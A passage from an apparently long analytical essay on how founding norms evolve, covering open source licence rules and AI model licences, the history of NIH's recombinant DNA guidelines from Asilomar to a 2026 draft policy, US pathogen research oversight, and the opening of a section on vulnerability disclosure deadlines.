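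Copyleft depended on an unstated assumption that complying with a licence was usually less work than rewriting the program. If a library can be replaced in five days, that assumption fails for many programs, and a contributor's veto is weaker too, because the project can quickly replace what she wrote. Large programs may be harder to replace for longer. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) describes AI-written replacements for seven Adobe applications, announced by their developer in October 2026, that only partially reproduced the originals. Asahi's move to the GPL gives it a remedy against people who copy its code into closed products or lightly disguise it. The move won't help against a rewrite so thorough that copyright doesn't apply, where the GPL has no more force than the MIT licence.

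### The ban on restricting use

Other norms concern what any open source licence may contain. Bruce Perens wrote the Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) 1998 Open Source Definition by adapting guidelines he had drafted for Debian, a Linux distribution. The definition bars licences from discriminating against any person or field of use, and gives business and genetic research as examples of such fields. Early supporters wanted companies to use open source software, and a ban on commercial use would have kept them away.

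The Open Source Initiative (OSI) reviews licences against its Open Source Definition, but it has no trademark on the words "open source". Company lawyers, Linux distributions and others mostly enforce the norm by insisting on an OSI-approved licence. They can apply this requirement strictly. Ramsey recounts that one team could not use a PHP tool because OSI had approved version 3.0 of the PHP licence but not version 3.01, although the two were practically identical. OSI approved version 3.01 in 2020.

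Some programmers have tried to forbid harmful uses anyway. In 2002 Douglas Crockford released software on the condition that people use it "for Good, not Evil". In 2019, amid protests over software companies' contracts with US immigration authorities, Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights. OSI said it was not an open source licence. Ehmke and others then promoted "ethical source" as a separate movement.

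Responsible AI Licenses, first proposed in 2018, applied a similar approach to AI. The makers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted versions in 2022. These licences let people use and modify a model but list forbidden uses, which in BLOOM's case include giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on a modified model has to pass on the list too, so the restrictions spread by the same method as copyleft. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted terms of this kind.

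Supporters argue that authors share responsibility for harm they can foresee, and that legislation arrives too late. A licence can also apply to users in countries whose laws allow the harmful use. Opponents reply that the terms are vague and hard to enforce. A supplier may not know whether a customer violates human rights, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to obey a programmer's licence. The enforcement objection is weaker than it seems, because the GPL also depends mostly on voluntary compliance by companies that want to avoid legal trouble.

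A more serious objection is that restrictions accumulate. Suppose a hospital's system contains 50 components, each with its own list of forbidden uses, and each list has a 3% chance of covering something the hospital does. The chance that at least one list forbids something the hospital does is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Even if every restriction is sensible, somebody has to read all 50 lists. The problem is smaller for AI models, because a product usually includes far fewer models than it does software libraries. That may be why use restrictions have spread further among models than in ordinary software.

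When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it called the model open source. But the licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission, and a linked policy banned some uses, including military ones. The Llama 3.2 licence withheld the image-reading models from people and companies based in the European Union. OSI said repeatedly that these terms were not open source. In November 2024 Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. A single owner can thus revise a use restriction quickly, though it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

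None of these efforts changed the 1998 definition. HashiCorp gave up both the open terms and the label, and advocates of ethical source adopted another label, so the norm stayed the same for everyone else. Meta kept the label but departed from the norm. If most people had come to accept Meta's usage, the meaning of "open source" would have changed without any amendment to the definition, which would have been a case of conversion.

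The ban on use restrictions doesn't look locked in. AI developers were newcomers with little invested in it, and many tried restricted licences. But several later chose standard permissive ones, including DeepSeek for its R1 model in January 2025 and OpenAI for its gpt-oss models that August. They may have done so just to gain more users, which is also why the early open source advocates adopted the ban.

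### The Open Source AI Definition

The 1998 definition requires source code, meaning the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify a program. The equivalent for an AI model is less clear. Developers can adapt a model using only its weights, the numbers that training produces, but they can't fully study or rebuild it without the training data.

On 28 October 2024 OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition. For a system to qualify, its developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but doesn't have to release the data itself. OSI judged that a few research models, such as Pythia and OLMo, would probably qualify and that Llama 2 would not.

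Meta rejected the idea of a single definition of open source AI. Many free software developers thought OSI had required too little, because a description of the data doesn't let anyone check or repeat the training. OSI answered that developers often have no right to publish the data, as with medical records, and that under a stricter rule almost no useful systems would qualify as open source. OSI has a fair point about what is achievable, but the critics are right that someone without the data is less free to study a model than someone with the source code is to study an ordinary program.

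In 2025 Fontana and another critic, Bradley Kuhn, stood for OSI's board on a platform that included repealing the AI definition. OSI disqualified them after the voting because they refused to sign its board member agreement unless it was changed. As a result, opponents could not use the election to revise the definition.

OSI's definition has no legal force of its own, and the EU's AI Act uses its own criteria to exempt some open source models from documentation duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny the exemption to models whose licences limit use to research or require large companies to seek permission. On those points the law agrees with the norm of 1998. By 2026 people commonly called a model "open-weight" if they could download its weights, often in place of the "open source" label that OSI and Meta had disputed. Walled Culture lists open source and open-weight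 systems side by side. The term "open-weight" leaves the training data and permitted uses unspecified, so a developer can call a model open-weight without meeting either of OSI's definitions.

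## How the recombinant DNA guidelines were relaxed and are now being replaced

NIH wrote its rules for recombinant DNA research in 1976 for the scientists it funded. Unlike an open source licence, the rules gave nobody a veto over changes, so NIH could formally revise them at any time. The first substantial change still took two and a half years. Over roughly the next two and a half years, NIH exempted most of the research from the rules, and in 2026 it proposed replacing the rules that remained.

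### From one experiment to a set of rules

The first worries concerned a single experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. A microbiologist telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson became director of NIH in 1975 and issued the Guidelines, so his accounts come from someone with a record to defend.

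In June 1973, at a Gordon Conference (an informal summer research meeting), Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cut DNA in a way that let pieces from different organisms be joined. Those present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and *Science* printed their letter in September. The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 his committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. The committee also asked NIH to set up an advisory body and proposed an international meeting.

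That meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the participants, most of whom were molecular biologists and knew little about infectious disease. When one panel presented detailed rules for work with bacteria, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted they had too little experience. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, promoted biological containment, a cheaper kind of protection that uses bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning, as the lunch bell rang, Berg put a provisional statement to the vote. Only four or five people opposed it, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause.

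NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules. By December it had a full draft. Fredrickson then insisted on a public hearing, which many of the scientists resented, and issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976.

### How the Guidelines worked

NIH defined four levels of physical containment, which Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes as follows:

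- P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations.
- P3 kept air flowing inwards through the whole laboratory.
- P4 confined all work to airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through glove ports.

The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant using K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with approved carriers for the foreign DNA. For EK2 and EK3, scientists weakened the strain further, for example by making it die in sunlight or depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They had to send data on the bacteria's survival to NIH, and RAC had to approve the weakened strains.

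The Guidelines matched each kind of experiment to a minimum combination of the two. A scientist who wanted to clone random pieces of primate DNA, for example, could use EK2 bacteria in a P4 laboratory or EK3 bacteria in a P3 laboratory, so weaker bacteria could partly make up for a less secure laboratory. NIH prohibited some experiments.

A biosafety committee at each university oversaw the work there, but NIH made most of the decisions. RAC advised on the rules, and an NIH office interpreted them and had to approve changes to projects already under way. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalled around 1979 that scientists had wanted this arrangement because they were used to panels of national experts and didn't want local colleagues second-guessing their experiments.

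The rules were enforced through research funding. NIH (1976) applied them to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors from the day of release, and other federal agencies soon adopted them for the research they funded. From January 1980, NIH let companies not bound by the funding condition register their biosafety committees voluntarily, and about 51 had done so by 1983.

### Thirty months without a change

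Fredrickson chose guidelines over regulations partly because they would be easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. In the text, NIH promised frequent revision but included no procedure for it, an omission Fredrickson later listed among the agency's own mistakes. Within six months the Guidelines clearly needed changing, yet they stayed, in his words, "practically frozen" until the end of 1978.

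Without an agreed procedure, opponents of the research could attack the way NIH made each change as well as the change itself. RAC began work on a revision in January 1977 and published a proposal in September. A two-day hearing followed in December, then meetings of experts on viruses and plant diseases. A second proposal, published in July 1978, filled 136 pages of the government's official journal. NIH mailed it to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses, and the health department's chief lawyer held another hearing. NIH issued the revised Guidelines on 22 December 1978, and they took effect on 2 January 1979.

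The revision lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), it also moved the burden of proof towards those who wanted special precautions. This shift matters most for experiments whose risks nobody has studied. Suppose a biologist wants to clone a gene from an obscure worm, with no evidence that the work is dangerous or safe. She will need a special laboratory if she has to prove the work safe, but can use an ordinary one if critics have to show a reason for concern.

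NIH also added the amendment procedure that it had left out in 1976:

1. Anyone may propose a change.
2. NIH publishes the proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting.
3. RAC discusses the proposal and the public's comments in open session, and votes.
4. NIH's director, or an official acting for the director, makes the final decision and publishes it.

RAC grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution.

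Changes then came about every three months. Talbot lists 13 published revisions and sets of decisions between April 1979 and August 1982. The main steps, taken from Talbot and Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, were these:

| Date | What changed | Research affected |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment in general, first exemptions | Exempted the classes with the lowest apparent hazard |
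| January 1980 | Lower containment for some K-12 experiments, and many scientists no longer had to notify NIH | K-12, used in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | Lower containment and lighter notification | Further types of host cell |
| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 and a few other hosts | Up to about four studies in five |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding | The remainder |

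The last column gives only a rough idea of how much research became exempt. The 80% figure is the share of studies that used K-12, and some of those stayed under the rules because they involved something more dangerous. NIH's 2002 Guidelines still exempted K-12 experiments, except those that needed special approval.

LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on RAC, wrote in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that RAC had essentially finished the task foreseen at Asilomar by about 1982. He thought the lack of a procedure for revising the original rules may have done more harm in 1976–78 than their strictness, because any proposal to revise them could look like an attempt to break them. The rules went unchanged for 30 months, then had 13 sets of changes in the next 44, which supports his view. But by 1979 Congress had also lost interest in passing a law and scientists knew more about the risks,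 so the new procedure may not explain the whole difference.

### What scientists learned about the risks

The Guidelines rested on the premise that foreign DNA might turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one. In June 1977 NIH brought infectious disease specialists to a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease.

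Some of this had already come up at Asilomar in 1975, where Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its DNA to other gut bacteria. One of the panels had also considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but the debate moved too quickly for people to think it through. Fredrickson accepted that the molecular biologists should have consulted experts on infection before they wrote the rules. Inviting different people could therefore have corrected part of the premise in 1975.

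Cloning viral DNA raised a separate worry, that bacteria might carry a cancer virus's DNA into someone's gut. In January 1978, virologists from the US and Europe met at Ascot in England and concluded that cloning pieces of a virus's DNA was no riskier, and usually less risky, than working with the virus itself, which laboratories already did. NIH put most of their recommendations into the December revision.

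The experiments designed to measure the risk came too late to explain that revision. In 1976 a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, planned a test with polyoma, a virus that infects mice. Researchers put the virus's DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that multiplies in bacteria. They tested whether the combined molecules could infect mouse cells. None was as infectious as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less infectious. But the work needed British approval and took two years. EMBO's committee was discussing the results in February 1980, more than a year after NIH had relaxed its rules.

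NIH ran a similar study with live mice. Opponents went to court to stop it, but in March 1978 a judge refused to block it. Mice fed or injected with bacteria carrying polyoma DNA did not become infected. NIH did not publish a plan for a wider programme of risk assessment until 1979.

The 1978 relaxation therefore relied on expert judgement about existing knowledge, and the experiments mainly supported the later steps. The experts turned out to be right. By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

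### Competition, politics and self-interest

The experts reached conclusions that suited them, whether or not those conclusions were correct. In February 1976, before it had any results, EMBO's committee argued that rules should be no stricter than NIH's. According to Cassata and de Chadarevian, the committee designed its experiment partly to get restrictions reduced. It recommended much lighter rules in November 1977, while the experiment was still under way. The organisers of the Ascot workshop did not officially invite the British body that regulated the research.

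Scientists had the same self-interest in 1974, when they stopped their own experiments, so it can't fully explain why they later relaxed the rules. Nor does it explain why they relaxed them most for E. coli K-12 and kept prior review for some other work. Unlike in 1974, they could now give reasons that outsiders accepted. The committee that exempted K-12 in 1981 had many more members from other backgrounds than the one that wrote the original rules.

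In April 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed making the Guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. RAC considered several versions of the proposal and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 to keep the Guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Walters explains that Fredrickson and RAC's chairman wanted to keep RAC partly to reassure the public. NIH had recently enforced the penalties by restricting the grants of a doctor who had used recombinant DNA on two patients without permission.

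International competition explains some of the timing. In 1974 Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, heard a colleague voice the suspicion that the Americans had called for a pause after getting the first results themselves. By late 1977 the Americans feared falling behind. France's main research body had drafted rules close to EMBO's recommendations, and French regulators had approved an experiment with DNA from an adenovirus, a kind of virus that can cause colds, in a P3 laboratory, when NIH would have required P4. John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, told NIH's December hearing about the difference, and the *New York Times* reported that European scientists were doing work that American rules prevented. The Ascot workshop took place the following month.

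EMBO's committee pressed NIH to relax its rules, then urged European governments to match NIH so that their scientists would not be at a disadvantage. Relaxation in one country thus became an argument for relaxation in others. This resembles increasing returns, except that each country gained by being slightly less strict than the others as well as by matching them. Such competition can make rules laxer than the evidence supports. That does not seem to have happened here, but nobody could have been certain of it in 1978.

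Fear of legislation had mixed effects. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills in 1977, some with heavy penalties, and scientists' organisations lobbied hard against them. The threat gave scientists another reason to publicise evidence that the work was safe, but it also made NIH more cautious. Walters suggests that a Congress ready to create a new regulator, together with an activist health secretary, may have slowed the revision. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The rules loosened fastest after the threat had faded, which is the opposite of what one would expect if scientists had relaxed them mainly to escape legislation.

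The Guidelines probably helped prevent stricter laws. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents reviewed it. The board's seven members included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none knew anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under NIH's rules with a few additions, and the council agreed. Without a national standard to adopt, the city would have had to write its own or extend the halt.

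### A high-security laboratory that nobody needed

Walters estimates that the early rules delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most. The rules also led people to build things.

In 1975 European governments were setting up the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, a shared laboratory in Heidelberg. Few European countries had the secure facilities that recombinant DNA research seemed to need, and scientists worried about falling behind the US. Britain offered the use of its laboratory at Porton Down, but most delegates disliked the idea of working inside a defence establishment. The laboratory's council instead approved a separate building in Heidelberg, with about 200 square metres of medium- and high-security space. It was expected to cost 5 million German marks (about $2 million) to build and furnish, plus 2.3 million in running costs.

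Builders finished it in November 1977, after the Falmouth workshop had undermined the case for it. Work at the P3 level began in early 1979. By November 1980 nobody had asked to use the P4 facilities, and many member countries had built their own P3 laboratories.

Scientists used the building for ordinary recombinant DNA work instead, and in June 1981 the director reported that it was probably the most crowded part of the laboratory. The governments lost only the extra cost of the P4 equipment, which they incurred because the rules were so precise. A general duty to take care would not have required airtight cabinets. Precise rules are easier to follow and enforce, but people invest in meeting them, and those investments may outlast the reason for the rule. Biological containment carried less of this risk, because a strain of bacteria is much cheaper to replace than a building.

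The P4 laboratory in Heidelberg did not create a lobby for keeping strict rules, even though such rules would have meant less competition for its owners. The scientists who wanted the building also wanted to do the research, and lighter rules let them do more of it.

### The draft policy of 2026

NIH kept amending the Guidelines for decades. In April 2024 it added requirements for laboratory research on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a population (NIH 2024). It had proposed these requirements only eight months earlier. In September 2025 NIH announced a broader effort to modernise its oversight of biosafety. It held six regional listening sessions and received more than two hundred comments, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

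On 19 August 2026 NIH published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines entirely. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October. By early December NIH had not announced a final version, so the existing Guidelines still applied. The new policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final text, in mid-2027 at the earliest.

The largest change is that the draft defines its scope by hazard rather than by technique. The Guidelines cover research that involves joining or synthesizing DNA and related molecules, while the draft covers biomedical laboratory research that may endanger human health and involves disease-causing organisms, genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants, toxins, or prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease).

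Suppose one university laboratory grows unmodified *Salmonella*, which causes food poisoning, and another adds a marker gene to a harmless bacterium. The first is more likely to make someone ill, but the Guidelines cover only the second, and even that may be exempt. The draft would also cover the *Salmonella* work.

The wider scope would give local committees more work, so NIH also proposes to let them delegate. At present the whole committee has to review a project. Under the draft, one member or a small group could approve specified types of lower-risk research. These include work with unmodified organisms of moderate risk and modified versions of harmless ones, so both laboratories in the example would probably qualify.

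A comparison by NIH (2026) sets out several other changes:

- Genetically modified plants would leave the policy, along with plant diseases that do not affect people.
- Local committees could lower the containment for organisms of moderate risk without NIH's permission. NIH would still have to approve the first such request for the most dangerous organisms.
- Institutions would have to post all incident reports on a public website, but would send NIH only the more serious ones.
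- Institutions would have to give NIH a written assurance that they will comply, and renew it every four years.

Some detailed material, including the gene-drive considerations and the lists that sort organisms by risk, would move from the policy into supporting documents. NIH could probably update these documents more easily than the policy itself, but researchers may treat the advice in them as optional.

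The draft would also extend the funding condition to all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, even if NIH funds none of its work with biohazards. NIH has asked for ideas on how to encourage institutions it does not fund to comply voluntarily.

### What has lasted

The draft would keep three features of the 1976 system: local committees, four levels of physical containment (now called biosafety levels) and enforcement through funding. None of these ways of handling risk depends on a particular belief about recombinant DNA. For example, the same committee can review work with viruses or plasmids, and the same airtight cabinet can contain either.

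The local committees survived by changing their role. In 1976 scientists wanted them to have as little power as possible, but NIH let them make more decisions as it relaxed the rules, and the draft would give them still more. The national committee, RAC, reviewed less and less laboratory research after 1982 and turned mainly to gene therapy. In 2019 NIH replaced it with a committee that advises on new biotechnologies.

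The detailed rules assigning experiments to containment levels were the least durable part of the guidelines, because they depended on guesses about particular organisms. NIH began lowering the required levels after two and a half years. The original list of prohibited experiments is also gone. Under the 2002 Guidelines, the most restricted experiments needed approval from the local committee and NIH's director after a review by the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC).

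By the early 1980s few scientists still believed that joining DNA was dangerous in itself, but NIH went on using the technique to define which research it oversaw long afterwards. This was probably because most scientists had become exempt and so had little reason to campaign against the definition. Laboratory workers and neighbours exposed to unmodified germs might have gained from a wider definition, but the Guidelines did not bind them.

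## What the Asilomar meeting left out

NIH's rules for recombinant DNA addressed only how to stop modified organisms from harming laboratory workers or escaping. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting had chosen that focus. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described the aim as reviewing the science and discussing how to deal with its potential biohazards. On the first morning Baltimore told participants that they would not discuss the genetic modification of people or the use of gene splicing in weapons.

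### The organisers' reasons and their critics

According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), Baltimore thought human genetic engineering was so bound up with values and politics that it would confuse the technical discussion. Berg told Grace that participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. He also said it seemed better to deal with the immediate problem than with every ethical dilemma that future medical uses might raise.

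Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that biological weapons also seemed a largely settled matter, because countries had recently signed a treaty banning them. But the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty in 1972, then secretly built up a huge weapons programme.

Some biologists objected at the time. Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues wrote *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* on behalf of Science for the People, a group of activist scientists. They argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. Fredrickson records that participants received the letter on the third day and never formally discussed it. The group's *Current Opinion* later called for a moratorium that would also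 cover biological warfare research.

The lawyer Roger Dworkin attended the meeting and described it in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978). Scientists outnumbered the four lawyers by about 35 to one. Until the third evening, the chair ignored questions about public policy or ruled them out of order. That evening Dworkin told the scientists they might be liable if their work injured anyone, which shocked them. The next day, several of the people drafting the final statement told him that the legal discussion had strongly influenced it.

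Dworkin thought the meeting came too late to consider whether anyone should do the research at all. He also thought it reached consensus only because its strongest critics had stayed away.

### Human gene transfer

The question of modifying people returned within a few years. In 1980 Martin Cline, the doctor whose grants NIH later restricted, gave genetically modified cells to two patients abroad. In 1982 a presidential commission suggested that RAC, NIH's advisory committee, might review such trials, and Congress held three days of hearings. In June 1983, 51 religious leaders and theologians signed a letter opposing genetic changes that people would pass on to their children.

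RAC had little laboratory work left and agreed to take on the new task. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) describes what it did next. In 1984 NIH appointed a working group of 15, including Walters. Only four members were laboratory scientists, and the rest were clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and policy experts. The group limited its guidance to changes in a patient's body cells, which children do not inherit. Over lunch on 1 April 1985, three members drafted a paragraph saying that RAC would not "at present" consider proposals for inherited changes. NIH kept that position, with minor rewording, until 2019. RAC thus reopened the subject that Baltimore had ruled out, but created a narrower exclusion.

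Researchers stood to gain from this wider scope. Walters and colleagues write that the group wanted to create a safe haven for treatments that affect only the patient. RAC's offer to review trials also prevented the creation of a new regulatory agency that several congressional leaders favoured.

RAC's role later shrank. In the mid-1990s NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, agreed that RAC no longer had to review every trial. Scrutiny increased again in 1999, after 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, but the field later became more routine. Finch and Gostin (2026), in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, describe a review that NIH requested in 2013 from a committee that Gostin chaired. The committee recommended that RAC examine only truly novel trials. After NIH adopted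 criteria for this in 2016, only about 1% of trials needed RAC's review. NIH ended RAC's reviews in 2019.

The advisory committee that replaced RAC did not review individual trials. It last met in September 2025, after NIH had told its members that it was closing the panel. The FDA still decides whether a gene therapy is safe and effective enough to sell, but Finch and Gostin point out that it has no power to consider objections based on values. Safety review is therefore permanent, but the federal committee that used to publicly debate the wider questions Baltimore set aside no longer exists.

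### Research that could make pathogens more dangerous

After the 2001 anthrax letters, the US government set up a board to advise on biological research that others might misuse. In late 2011 the board asked two journals to leave out details from papers by two NIH-funded teams that had made bird flu more transmissible between laboratory animals. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted a year. The board withdrew its objection in March 2012, after the teams had revised their papers, and both journals published them.

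NIH's Guidelines already covered the containment of modified viruses. But the government had no regular way to decide in advance whether such a project was worth the risk, or whether to publish the results. It then issued a series of policies:

| Date | What the government did | What this covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Told funding agencies to review risky projects | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed pathogens and toxins |
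| September 2014 | Told research institutions to review them as well | The same list |
| October 2014 | Paused new funding | Some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
| 2017 | Required a special review before funding, and ended the pause | Pathogens that research might make more able to cause a pandemic |
| May 2024 | Merged the earlier policies | A longer list, plus enhanced pandemic pathogens |
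| May 2025 | Suspended some funding and ordered a new policy | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful |
| July 2026 | Banned federal funding for such research | Any biological agent, if the research could seriously harm society |

The 2012 dispute was mainly about misuse, which the Asilomar organisers had excluded. The 2014 pause followed accidents in government laboratories, and accidents had been the meeting's main subject. The Covid-19 pandemic then made the issue more political, because some people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order issued the day before required officials to replace it within 120 days, and they took more than 14 months.

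In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called the new policy the first explicit prohibition of this research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has no list of pathogens and requires researchers to judge for themselves whether a project might fall under the ban and attest to their answer in writing. If a project might fall under it, a panel at their institution analyses the risks and benefits, and an independent national body reviews the project before any agency funds it. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

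A list is easy to apply but misses any pathogen that nobody thought to include. Without a list, more depends on judgement. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter control, told reporters that agencies could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also quotes a harsher critic, the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, who thinks the government meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The suspensions that began in 2025 give some support to the worry that the policy covers too much research. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

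Like NIH's 1976 rules, the policy can't stop privately funded research, which according to its text would take legislation. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report such work each year even if it is funded from elsewhere. The policy only encourages other institutions to set up equivalent oversight.

### Hurlbut's critique

Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation, not the specific rules it developed. Under this approach, scientists raise the alarm, decide what the danger is and propose the remedy. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay Hurlbut co-wrote in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that scientists narrow the discussion to the risks they know best, so everyone else has to defer to them and they can dismiss wider objections as ignorance. Senator Edward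 Kennedy similarly complained in the 1970s that the Asilomar scientists were making public policy "in private".

The essay's main example is the release of modified organisms outdoors, which the Asilomar scientists did not consider because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. When the US later approved modified crops with little public notice, activists had to sue to make the government follow existing environmental law. The essay treats the long international conflict over these crops as a reopening of everything Asilomar had excluded. That probably overstates the meeting's influence, since companies' patents and European distrust of food regulators would have caused conflict whatever the scientists had discussed in 1975.

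Scientists have certainly gone on using the model. Berg and Baltimore joined a call in 2015 for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, and AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 to agree on principles for AI. But Hurlbut undervalues the rules, some of which laboratories still follow. And in pathogen research, the US government has taken over decisions that scientists once made themselves, although it still relies on them to identify the risky projects.

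### Would a wider agenda have worked?

The organisers argue that a narrow agenda made agreement possible. They had three and a half days to resolve a pause on research. If a group has an 80% chance of agreeing on each of three unrelated questions, its chance of agreeing on a statement that settles all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. Human genetic engineering and weapons would probably have been much harder to agree on than laboratory safety, and few participants knew much about either.

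The fiftieth anniversary meeting, in February 2025, took the opposite approach. Its lead organiser, the historian Luis Campos, described it as an effort to grapple with criticisms of the first meeting, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. About 300 people came, including artists, ethicists, journalists, government officials and members of indigenous organisations. They discussed five themes, among them biological weapons, the release of modified organisms, and AI in biology.

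Over the next three months participants drafted and voted on separate "entreaties" rather than a single statement, and the organisers published all 27 that at least 10% of attendees endorsed. The entreaties include a condemnation of biological weapons and a suggestion for tiers of access to AI models used in biology, inspired by the biosafety levels that grew out of the 1975 meeting.

Making Science Public's blog post *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the scientists of 1975 committed themselves to a course of action, which NIH could turn into rules. The 2025 entreaties ask other people to act, and the people who sign them promise nothing. The 10% threshold also let the meeting publish views that 90% of attendees had not endorsed.

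This comparison is consistent with the organisers' defence but can't confirm it. In 1975 NIH was waiting for advice, and the scientists couldn't resume their experiments until they had reached some agreement. The 2025 meeting had no such deadline. The field had also changed. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who helped lead the 2025 discussions on AI, told Michigan Public (2025) that very few people did this work in 1975, so they could more or less keep it under control, but the tools are now cheap and widespread.

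Even if the defence is correct, it only justifies leaving the other questions out of one meeting. The organisers could have kept their agenda and asked NIH or Congress to set up a separate forum on human genetic engineering, with a deadline for its report.

### Does scope outlast content?

At first glance, a founding norm's scope seems harder to change than its requirements. NIH relaxed its containment rules less than four years after Asilomar, but RAC took on human gene transfer only after nine years, and the government's first policy on the misuse of pathogen research came after 37.

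But those intervals mostly reflect when the problems became pressing. NIH approved RAC's new role about four years after Cline's attempt, and the 2012 policy came months after the dispute over the flu papers. The draft biosafety policy of August 2026 would widen the scope further by bringing unmodified pathogens under NIH's rules. Some requirements have outlasted the exclusions, such as the four containment levels that laboratories still use.

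Widening a norm's scope seems to take a different kind of pressure than relaxing its rules. Scientists campaigned to relax the containment rules because the rules slowed their work. A wider scope usually gives the people already under a norm more to do, so they seldom ask for it. The subjects that Asilomar had left out came back only after an unauthorised experiment, alarm over two papers, and lawsuits. Gene transfer was easier to add because researchers wanted the protection that RAC's approval would give them. The government mostly dealt with the other subjects by layering separate policies alongside NIH's Guidelines.

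The July 2026 policy also excludes purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, from its ban unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. But unlike the Asilomar organisers, the government has arranged to return to the subject. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI in biology, and must review the whole policy at least every four years.

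## How vulnerability disclosure deadlines changed

The rules for reporting software flaws still come mostly from the people who find them, whereas governments now write most of the rules for pathogen research. Publishing a flaw pushes the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) to fix it, but also tells attackers about it. Keeping it secret is also risky, because an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it until the vendor writes a fix and users install it.

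A disclosure deadline makes sense if vendors can write a fix in the time allowed and nobody else is likely to find the flaw before then. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and the AI company Anthropic both shortened their deadlines, mainly because they no longer believed a flaw was likely to stay undiscovered by others for that long.

### From no deadline to 90 days

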